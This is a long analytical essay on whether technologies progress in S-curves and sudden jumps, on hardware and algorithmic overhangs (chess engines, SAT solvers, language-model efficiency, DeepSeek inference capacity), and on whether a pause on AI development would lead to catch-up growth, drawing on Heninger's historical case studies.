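Heninger's post doesn't list the three changes, but the history of the fourth generation shows how such changes can depend on one another. Older repeaters turned light into an electrical signal and back, so a fibre carrying several wavelengths needed separate equipment for each wavelength at every station. In the late 1980s, two research groups demonstrated powerful amplifiers made of fibre containing the element erbium. The optics society Optica notes that such an amplifier works across a band far wider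 than a single signal needs.

According to the trade magazine Laser Focus World, this revived interest in wavelength-division multiplexing, or sending separate signals down one fibre at different wavelengths. Engineers first had to make the amplifiers strengthen every wavelength equally. If one signal gained 25% more than another at each amplifier, it would be about 23 times as strong after 14 of them. By the end of 1994, a Bell Labs team had sent 16 signals through 1,420 kilometres of fibre with 14 amplifiers.

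Multiplexing was therefore little use over long distances until the right amplifier was available. The speed of the later rise is also unsurprising. If three changes each improve performance fivefold but none works without the others, the whole 125-fold gain becomes available when the last one arrives. It is less clear why performance returned to the old trend instead of ending up above or below it, and we can't tell from one case whether that was a coincidence.

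Even here, the missing step delayed an improvement rather than the whole industry, because telephone companies were already using the earlier generations. Investment also rose in the 1990s as internet traffic grew, so the new design was not the only cause of the faster progress.

The rise was also gradual enough that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no single advance in fibre between 1975 and 2000 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts has since found errors on the page but doesn't think they affect this conclusion. Optica estimates that the capacity of a single fibre grew about a hundredfold per decade on average over thirty years. A forecaster could have ignored the separate generations when looking decades ahead, but not when looking three years ahead.

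### Whether other technologies follow S-curves

Accelerators and fibre may be unusually tidy cases. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing and innovation, tested the idea on 14 technologies in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump by irregular amounts, rather than follow a single S-curve.

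Sood, James and colleagues (2012) later turned this pattern into a forecasting method in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which studied 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, monitors and printers. Their model, Step And Wait, predicts how long performance will stay flat and how large the next improvement will be. They hid the last five years of each record and compared the model's forecasts with those of other methods. Some versions also used background facts, such as when a technology was introduced and how many competitors it had.

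| Forecasting method | Median error | Median error with background facts |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 is a miss of about 22%. The S-curve did worse than a forecast of no change.

This result is weaker evidence against S-curves than it sounds. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, so the line stays flat if a laboratory makes steady progress but its company releases nothing new. They also assumed that no small improvements happened between the recorded steps. Many such records barely change over five years, so a forecast of no change does well. S-curves predict the next few years of products poorly, but we can't tell from these data how smoothly the underlying engineering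 improves.

Companies' decisions can affect the curve's shape in other ways. *Choosing Technology*, a paper on start-up strategy, discusses why founders' choices should matter if a technology's nature fixes its path, and examines the S-curve in terms of those choices. A founder who spends longer exploring designs may have a worse product at first and a better one later.

Across the 25 technologies, long waits did not generally lead to large jumps, although one did with fibre. Technologies with longer predicted waits tended to have smaller predicted steps (correlation −0.32). Incandescent bulbs, for example, improved by about 12% every 20 years, while fibre-optic transmission speeds rose about ninefold every two years. However, after allowing for other factors such as age and competition, Sood and colleagues found that technologies with a history of long waits took somewhat larger steps. A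 long stall is therefore weak evidence that a big improvement is coming.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster might instead ask how often technologies make sudden leaps of any kind. By 2020, AI Impacts had expanded its search for them to 38 trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on some measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any ship before it. About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends that people already suspected of containing sudden leaps.

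Some of these jumps did not depend on solving one last problem. The *Great Eastern* was so large mainly because its backers paid for a very large ship. Heninger also reports that accelerating growth precedes a jump more often than a pause does. A long stall followed by sudden success does happen, but it doesn't seem to be the usual pattern.

Someone who thought AI forecasters were underestimating jumps looked through the histories of a different sample of about 50 technologies, chosen more or less at random, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had plausibly made a big leap. The forecasters had been using a figure of about 5% for AI.

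The 24% depends on some quick judgements about what had jumped. Petroleum was on the list because people suddenly used much more of it, but a critic pointed out that this doesn't mean they suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling. The list also included the transistor, though the cost of computation fell at almost the same rate before and after engineers invented the modern type in 1959.

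According to the entry on printing, Europe benefited from an overhang because China had already invented printing for a script that was harder to print. Another reader replied that Gutenberg almost certainly had no contact with Chinese printers, and that his method of casting large numbers of identical letters had no Chinese precedent. The list's compiler then marked the claim as probably wrong.

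The critic accepted several of the other jumps, including nuclear weapons, but had a more important objection. The 24% is the chance of a leap at some point in a technology's history, not at a particular moment such as when AI reaches roughly human ability. If it were spread evenly over sixty years, any given five-year period would have a 2% chance. Jumps are unlikely to be spread that evenly, and there may be reasons to expect one near human ability, but those have to come from an argument about AI rather than from the list of jumps.

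### AI tests and the combined trend

AI progress looks sudden or steady depending on what one measures. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles and games that people can solve without special training. When the second version came out in March 2025, the best AI systems scored in the low single digits of percent. By February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini had scored about 85%.

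The third version, which uses interactive games with no instructions, came out in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score was 0.5% at first, 30% in July and 63% in September. The September model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored almost 100% when it ran with extra software to manage its context (the working record of what it has seen and done). So the software around a model can account for a large part of such a jump in scores.

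Combined scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise much more evenly. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates one acceleration to April 2024. After that date, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before.

These two pictures are compatible because Epoch AI builds the index on the assumption that a model's score on any one test follows the logistic formula, with general capability in place of time. Each test has its own midpoint and steepness. If capability rises 15 points a year and the steepness $k$ is 1/3, scores go from 5% to 95% in about 14 months. If $k$ is 2/3, they take about seven months. A test can therefore go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in well under a year without any change in the pace of AI progress.

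Some of the S-shape also comes from how people design tests. A percentage can't go below zero or above 100, so any test that goes from unsolved to solved must flatten at both ends. Designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so scores almost always start low. Developers may then work on that kind of task because the test has revealed the weakness.

A series of S-curves can add up to an almost straight line if enough of them overlap. Suppose scores on each test take 18 months to go from 5% to 95%, and a new test reaches its midpoint every six months. Once the series is under way, the growth rate of the total varies by less than 1%. If a new test reaches its midpoint only every two years, the total's growth rate varies from less than a third of its average to about twice its average. Optical fibre had only a few generations, so its S-curves remained visible. The index combines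 many tests, so abrupt success on one has little effect on it.

A steady index is therefore weak evidence about what causes AI progress. It could rise steadily because researchers are solving a long series of separate problems, or because more compute is making models better in general. The index does make it unlikely that a single missing step held back most of the measured abilities between 2023 and 2026. It can't rule out a missing ability that the tests barely measure, such as learning on the job over several months.

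### Whether reasoning models were a missing step

The best candidate for a solved step in recent AI is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The main ingredients were older. For decades, researchers had used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and by 2022 they had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps.

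Results on the first ARC-AGI test look like a stall that ended when developers found a missing step. The best general-purpose language models scored 0% in 2020 and only 5% in 2024, even though developers had made them much larger and trained them much more. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had scored 76%, or 88% with about 172 times as much compute for answering. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the test's public puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from practice, but earlier models had scored far lower.

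The wider record fits the last-step view less well. Language models had hundreds of millions of users before they could reason in this way, and the Epoch index was already rising by about eight points a year. Reasoning seems more like a new generation of fibre, which improved a product people were already buying.

Epoch AI's estimated acceleration also came five months before o1-preview. That gap may mean little, since the estimate depends on the few models that set new records. But developers changed other things in the same period, including how much they spent and how they prepared their training data, so we can't tell from the index how much of the acceleration came from reasoning.

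If reasoning is a single design improvement of the kind Heninger describes, its gains should eventually shrink. But two years after o1-preview, the index was still rising by about 14 points a year. Developers may still be perfecting the design, or they may be sustaining the pace by using far more compute for reinforcement learning, which used little at first. They may also have found further improvements, each with its own S-curve, whose effects are combined in the index.

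## How much progress waits in hardware that already exists

People can keep writing better programs for a computer after it is built. If a program written today gets far more out of a 1999 machine than any program available in 1999 did, the machine had unused potential all along. Today's chips may have unused potential too. Researchers can't test them with programs that haven't been written yet, but they can run recent programs on old machines to see how large this overhang of compute used to be.

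### Old and new chess programs

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed answering that question with two chess matches. In one, an old program runs on a computer typical of its time, and the experimenter finds how little compute a new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to win. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result.

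He expected the matches to give different answers because programmers write for the computers they have. The match at the old program's level measures the improvement in software, while the match at the new program's level also includes the advantage of software designed for faster machines. For example, the new program might win with 1% of the old computer's speed, but the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's speed.

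In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke had already tested how a new program would play on old hardware. The program was Stockfish 8, which searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with rules that people wrote. hippke simulated old computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine, which has the same effect as giving a slower machine the same thinking time. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. hippke then used published speed tests to work out which year's computers could have examined that many positions.

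Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2850 when he lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Stockfish 8, a later chess program, needed only about 68 million instructions a second to reach 2850. The Intel 486 chip in a good home computer of 1994 managed about 70 million, so it could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level. This comparison put the overhang, the progress that better software could have drawn from existing hardware, at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

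In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke measured Stockfish's speed on old processors more directly and moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary programs on home computers reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so the gap was still roughly ten years. But the revised figures no longer support the idea that a home computer could have beaten Kasparov before Deep Blue did. The dates are rough because the speeds for old machines may be wrong by a factor of a few.

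In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran the opposite test, first matching Stockfish against a much older program called Rebel 6. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match did not show how much worse Rebel was. Two versions of Stockfish were close enough in strength to compare. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good desktop processors had become only about 8 times as fast in those eight years.

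The eightfold speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on an independent rating list and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hippke credited compute with 30–50% of the progress. This probably overstates compute's share, because both gaps mainly reflect software gains on similar hardware. The 189 points should therefore be added to each gap, which makes compute's share roughly a quarter to a third. The split might be different in longer games, since these lasted 30 seconds or less.

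### Why the direction of the test matters

Extra compute helps a chess program much less when the program already has plenty. This table draws on the ratings hippke published for Stockfish 8, and each row has one sixteenth as many positions as the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
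| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

A software improvement of 97 points is equivalent to sixteen times the compute at the top of the table, but to less than a doubling at the bottom. The same improvement therefore looks enormous if you ask how much more compute an old program would need to reach modern strength, and modest if you ask how little compute a modern program would need to reach the old strength.

Christiano later compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. With Stockfish 8, a team could have won that championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on compute as the winner did. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But old software basically can't play at the 2015 level on any practical amount of hardware. Christiano thought the factor of fifty mattered most for predicting sudden jumps, because it is the advantage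 a team would have had if it had obtained twenty years of ideas early.

Programs based on neural networks do worse on old machines. A network does a great deal of arithmetic for each position, which suits graphics chips much better than old processors, and a large network may not fit in an old computer's memory. The network-based Leela Chess Zero can reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with half the compute. Training the network would also have been hopeless on the home computers of the 1990s. If advanced AI relies on such networks, old chips may have less unused potential than the Stockfish results suggest.

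A more basic objection to saying that chess programmers missed ten years of possible progress is that the experiments show only that a computer of the 1990s could have run a much better program, not that anybody could have written one. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. By hippke's figures, a top desktop processor of 2021 examines about 11,500 times as many positions a second as a Pentium of 1995, so an hour of testing on the newer processor would have taken the Pentium about 16 months. Programmers could have played quicker games, but they would still have learned much less from them. Christiano also wanted the tests to exclude endgame tables and other knowledge that large computers had produced. Some of the better software was a result of better hardware, as people who hold the resource view would expect.

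Chess ratings also give little support to the idea of a single missing step. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that equalled more than ten years of earlier progress. A jump in 2008 equalled four years, but hippke thought it was an artefact of that rating list. Programmers seem to have exploited the overhang through many small improvements, while faster computers kept adding to it.

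Chess may not be typical. A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that a single paper has sometimes cut the compute a problem needs by twenty orders of magnitude, while progress on other problems has come almost entirely from hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power. Sutton claims that compute matters more than cleverness, and these figures fit that claim better than hippke's results do.

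### A contest between logic programs

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a similar contest on an actual old computer. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true, or shows that there aren't any. Engineers use these programs to check chip designs, among other things. Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

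The new solvers solved 106, 98 and 77 problems on a computer from 1999. The old solvers solved 93, 76 and 71 on a computer from 2019. Individually, then, the new software on the old machine did better. But if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group can solve it, the result is a tie:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
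| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had a slight advantage but that there was no clear winner. Their figures also suggest that dividing the credit is partly a mistake. New software alone added 37 problems, and so did new hardware, but the two together added 111. (The number of problems solved is a crude measure, because some are much harder than others.)

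The solvers also suited the computers of their own time. MapleSAT, which won a major competition in 2019, ranked first among the new solvers on the new computer but last on the old one. Twenty years of better hardware barely helped Grasp, a solver from 1996, which solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

### How fast language models are becoming more efficient

It would be very expensive to train old kinds of language model with as much compute as the largest new ones use, so researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from published results. They pick a level of performance and look for the least training compute that reached it in each year. If a model needed $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and an equally good one needed $10^{23}$ two years later, algorithms improved threefold a year. Researchers can also estimate how much performance rises with compute and attribute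 the rest of the improvement to algorithms.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year and about a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates of about three- and fourfold a year. Their agreement with the 2.8-fold figure adds only limited support, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other comes from the falling prices of open models.

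Other estimates are much higher. The tenfold figure mentioned earlier, for the whole process of making a model, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, although Cunningham and colleagues also list a 3.5-fold figure. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which combines estimates of training compute with scores on an index of many tests. For each score, it tracks the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The result depends on how much weight each score gets. According to the discussion of the post on LessWrong, the rates for three of the scores are 16- to 26-fold, and the data leave out commercial models whose training compute nobody outside the company knows well.

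These estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Many include only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training in reasoning, which by one estimate is equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. Preparing models for particular tests can also inflate estimates based on test scores.

MIRI's figure also measures how little compute developers need to catch up with a level somebody else has already reached. Latecomers can copy methods that are known to work, and they can train a small model on a larger model's answers. The compute used for the larger model then doesn't appear in their own total. Catching up therefore takes much less compute, but that doesn't show how fast the leading companies can move ahead.

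The choice of figure matters a lot because the gains compound. Suppose a model takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. After three years of threefold annual gains, an equally good model would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$. After three years of sixtyfold annual gains, it would take less than $5 \times 10^{19}$, well below estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Sixtyfold seems implausible as a lasting rate, though it may describe a short period of rapid catching up.

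### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute it needed without each. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they produced a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

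They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP typical of notable models in 2023 gave a total gain from algorithms of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

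One invention can therefore look like many years of steady progress. Let $g(C)$ be how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match a modern Transformer trained with compute $C$. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply roughly

$$g(C) \propto C^{0.35},$$

so ten times the compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.2 times as large. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which raises $g$ by about 63% a year. After five years, somebody comparing new models with LSTMs would report a further elevenfold gain from algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything in that time. Comparing the same models with an ordinary Transformer would show no growth at all. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the error as mistaking one improvement that grows with compute for a stream of new ones.

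The exact figures are uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so the results for large models are a very long extrapolation. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data quality and did not cover inventions after 2023, including reasoning models. Their total is also a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold estimate. Still, the two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain even when the researchers altered the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction.

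Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show what this could mean for forecasts. Analysts usually assume that capability $C$ is the product of algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$. In the extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $A$ is 100 and $T$ is 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves it at 100, but ten times the compute raises it to 10,000, because the extra compute also lets developers make full use of the algorithms they already have. An analyst who divided capability by compute would conclude that the algorithms had become ten times better, although they had not changed.

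In this example, compute is the binding constraint and the overhang is in algorithms. Compute and algorithms aren't separate bottlenecks, because the benefit of one depends on how much there is of the other. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if chip supplies stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow too. Researchers might even reject a good idea because it did worse than existing methods in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the slowdown might be milder if researchers turned to methods for small training runs.

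Whether extra chips would sit idle also depends on what people know how to do with them. Karpathy, in a comment quoted by Willison (2024), recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. After GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a larger model was better at a wide range of tasks, he would have known exactly what to do with one. But AlexNet showed a good use for more compute in 2012, so at least part of what Karpathy lacked in 2011 was an idea close at hand.

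### How many copies a training cluster can run

The chips that trained a large model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends. This surplus appears after every large training run, unlike an overhang caused by a ban on such runs.

Its size is fairly easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations for each of a model's $N$ parameters and each of the $D$ tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If training lasts $t$ seconds and each copy handles $r$ tokens a second, then the number of copies the same chips could run is

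$$n = \frac{6ND/t}{2Nr} = \frac{3D}{rt}.$$

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model makes both jobs harder in the same proportion.

For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It later reported that its models generated about 21 tokens a second for each user. With these figures, the formula gives about 450,000 copies.

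In practice, the number is lower because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory when a model generates tokens one at a time. DeepSeek also published figures for a day in February 2025 when it ran V3 and a related model, R1, on an average of about 1,800 H800s. The models generated 168 billion tokens that day, or 1.9 million a second, and processed 608 billion tokens of input. At the same rate per chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 could generate 2.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 100,000 copies at once.

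This is far more than the 1,250 copies in the earlier guess about GPT-4, even though DeepSeek used fewer chips. The GPT-4 estimate was based on eight chips per copy, but a group of chips can serve hundreds of users at once by processing their requests together. DeepSeek's models also use only a small part of their network for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run them.

A copy in this calculation is one stream of text, which is far from equivalent to an employee. DeepSeek's copies kept about 5,000 tokens in memory on average. A system working on a large program may need to keep hundreds of thousands, so far fewer copies would fit on the same chips. Reasoning models also write much more text for each task. The figures are from early 2025, and the number of copies for another company's latest model could easily be ten times higher or lower. The world's older computers would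 add little, because many lack the memory or the kind of chip that a large network needs.

The value of the copies depends on what the model can do. DeepSeek was already running tens of thousands of copies at once in February 2025, which mostly answered people's questions. If a model could do the work of an AI researcher, the company could run 100,000 copies on the day training finished, more than the research staff of any AI company. But they would take up every chip in the cluster, so the company would have to shut many of them down to free compute for the others' experiments.

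## Whether a pause leads to faster growth afterwards

Old chess computers had unused potential because nobody had written better programs for them, but a law could also leave chips unused when people know what to do with them. In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger imagined a worldwide five-year ban on making AI more capable, after which governments lifted every restriction. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the ban, so companies could train much larger models than before once it ended, and AI might quickly make up most of the missed progress.

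Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because progress might speed up afterwards. They think that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced models, and that a sudden jump would leave little time to study each one. The public would also have less time to get used to one level of ability before the next arrived. Heninger wrote that if we knew catch-up growth would follow, it might be better not to pause, and to hope that a shortage of compute kept progress smooth.

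The argument assumes that compute is the main limit on AI progress when the pause ends, so developers could use the new chips straight away. If progress instead depends on an idea that nobody has had, five more years of better chips would mostly add to the surplus of compute.

### How big the jump could be

The LessWrong post *against argument from overhang risk* doubts that a pause would store up a dangerous jump. One commenter disagreed and tried to calculate the jump. Suppose that every year hardware per dollar improves by a factor $h$, algorithms by a factor $a$, and spending on the largest training run by a factor $s$. If all three keep growing during a pause of $T$ years, the effective compute of the largest run can then rise at once by a factor of

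$$J = (h \times a \times s)^T.$$

The commenter's figures amount to yearly factors of 4, 4 and 2, which multiply to a jump of about 32,000-fold for a three-year pause. The hardware figure is too high because it assumes three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last. Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart.

With more typical figures, hardware per dollar doubles every two years, algorithms give a threefold gain each year and spending doubles every year. The table converts the jumps into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that tripling effective compute adds about seven points. The last column assumes a normal pace of 15 points a year.

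| What keeps growing during a three-year pause | Jump in effective compute | Index points | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 2.8-fold | 7 | 0.5 |
| Hardware and spending | 23-fold | 20 | 1.4 |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 610-fold | 42 | 2.8 |
| All three, at the commenter's rates | 32,768-fold | 68 | 4.5 |

On these figures, AI fully catches up only if all three inputs grow as fast as they would have without a pause. Better chips alone recover about half a year of the three years lost. The commenter's rates would put AI well ahead of where it would have been with no pause, which is another sign that those rates are too high.

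### Heninger's search for precedents

Heninger looked for precedents in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and a set of 21 AI Impacts case studies, which together provided several hundred graphs. Most of the database's 135 entries track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced, while most of the case studies track the best performance achieved to date.

He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth that returned to the trend. When he found that pattern, he looked into the cause. He counted a case only if something external had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

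He concluded that there were no good examples of an external pause followed by faster growth. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many others showed a pause followed by growth at the old rate or a slower one. Optical fibre showed almost exactly the right pattern of a pause and then faster growth, and particle accelerators were similar, but their pauses were internal. Fast growth after an internal pause is unsurprising, because the pause ends when somebody solves the problem that caused it. An external pause, such as one caused by a war or a law, can end without anybody having learned anything.

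The search is less conclusive than the number of graphs suggests. A technology can be used to test the claim only if something external stopped it, its inputs kept improving and the obstacle then went away. Heninger doesn't say how many cases met these conditions, and there may have been very few. If there were three, and each had a 50% chance of catch-up growth, he would have had a one-in-eight chance of finding none.

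A reader of the AI Impacts post gave a reason why AI might differ from the technologies in the search. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a ban on that research builds up no surplus to use later. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause.

AI's history partly supports this reply. Moravec described thirty years in which AI programs gained almost no computing power, largely because budgets were tight, which makes the period more like an external pause than an internal one. The rapid progress after 1990 looks like catch-up growth, but it was not sudden. Even after eight years, programs had made up only a small part of the hundred-thousandfold growth in computing power they had missed.

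### Fast cars, alcohol and nuclear reactors

The closest match Heninger found was the land speed record. John Cobb drove at about 370 miles an hour in August 1939, and the Second World War then stopped further attempts. He reached 394 in 1947, but nobody made much more progress until 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 in a jet-powered car. By November 1965 he had reached 601.

Heninger's explanation is that a fast car depends above all on its engine, and engines kept improving while the record did not change. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

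The record rose by about 14 miles an hour a year between 1927 and 1939, and by about 85 a year between 1963 and 1965. If it had kept rising at the earlier pace after 1939, it would have reached about 730 miles an hour in 1965. So even this burst did not bring the record back to its old trend, and another pause followed.

The war is also a poor explanation for most of the delay, since it ended 18 years before the fast growth began. For much of that time, record-breakers were waiting for an engine they were allowed to buy. Heninger points out that nobody needs a very fast car, and that even the most expensive record attempts have cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

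Prohibition, which made alcohol illegal in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is a better example of a ban that a government later reversed. American industry improved a great deal in those years, and distillers and brewers abroad kept working, so production might have become much cheaper as soon as the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after, but he found that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a collapse in prices. However, 1933 was one of the worst years of the Great Depression. People had also been making alcohol for thousands of years, so there was probably no trend of fast improvement to return to.

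Heninger used nuclear power to show what people expect from lifting restrictions. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't predict a millionfold drop, which is roughly what catching up with the old trend would now require.

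That millionfold figure comes from fitting a line to prices from 1963 to 1966 and extending it for almost sixty years. Costs would have had to fall by nearly a fifth every year, and the cost of the steel and concrete in a reactor would have stopped that decline long before then. Regulators never lifted the rules, so nuclear power provides no evidence of what happens after a pause. One reader thought it did have an overhang of designs, because engineers had developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anybody had built. The industry had also lost workers and factories, so this reader expected growth to be slow at first if the rules were relaxed, and faster once the industry had replaced them.

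### American warships after the Washington treaty

Another reader suggested warships. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers almost stopped building battleships. The treaty system broke down in 1936, and the United States built an enormous fleet during the Second World War. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized carrier. On that basis, the American carrier force grew more than eightfold, from the equivalent of 7.3 ships to 61.2. Aircraft had improved greatly while few ships were being built, so the new carriers were also far more useful than the old ones.

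Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other major navy. A naval historian who blogs as Bean then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They combine warships with supply ships, and ships in service with ships in reserve. They also give the wrong years for the last battleship and the first nuclear submarine, and some totals seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger knew of no figures for the period that were accurate to within a factor of two.

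Better figures might not have settled the question, because the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country is willing to spend. Bean argued that the United States would have built a large fleet in any war with Japan, but that without the war it would not have had more than thirty full-sized carriers in 1945, even if there had never been a treaty. The reader also counted ships without measuring their quality.

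The naval treaty years are more useful as a warning about how people respond to limits. American designers got more capability out of each ton, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left. The United States also finished two half-built battlecruisers as aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. A cap on training runs could likewise push AI companies towards methods that the cap doesn't cover.

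### Whether a laboratory would catch up

Because history offers so few tests, it makes sense to consider how AI progress itself would respond to a pause. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, also published by AI Impacts, starts with two simple models. In one, a laboratory returns to an underlying trend as soon as it is allowed to train larger models. In the other, it resumes at the old rate, so a two-year pause makes every later model two years late. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. How much ground a laboratory recovers also determines whether a company that pauses alone gives up its lead.

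He suggests imagining that somebody in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, using about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by outside estimates. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the 2018 model would have been about as good as one trained in 2022 with an eightieth of that compute, which is better than GPT-3 but much worse than GPT-4. This comparison favours the 2018 model, since it assumes that engineers at the time could have kept such a large run working.

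A cap on compute might also lead companies to put more effort into algorithms, which would make the later jump larger. Stein-Perlman doubts this because he suspects that people who build larger training runs can't easily switch to finding better methods, and some methods become worthwhile only in large models.

### Whether the limit would end suddenly

Growth can jump after a pause only if the limit is lifted or someone gets around it. Heninger thinks overhangs are rare partly because limits often stay in place. Legislators have more to gain from passing rules than from repealing them. The coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is about to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence than before.

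When governments and scientific bodies end a ban, they also tend to replace it with milder restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and scientists complied. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of those guidelines have since been dropped, but Heninger reports that the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.

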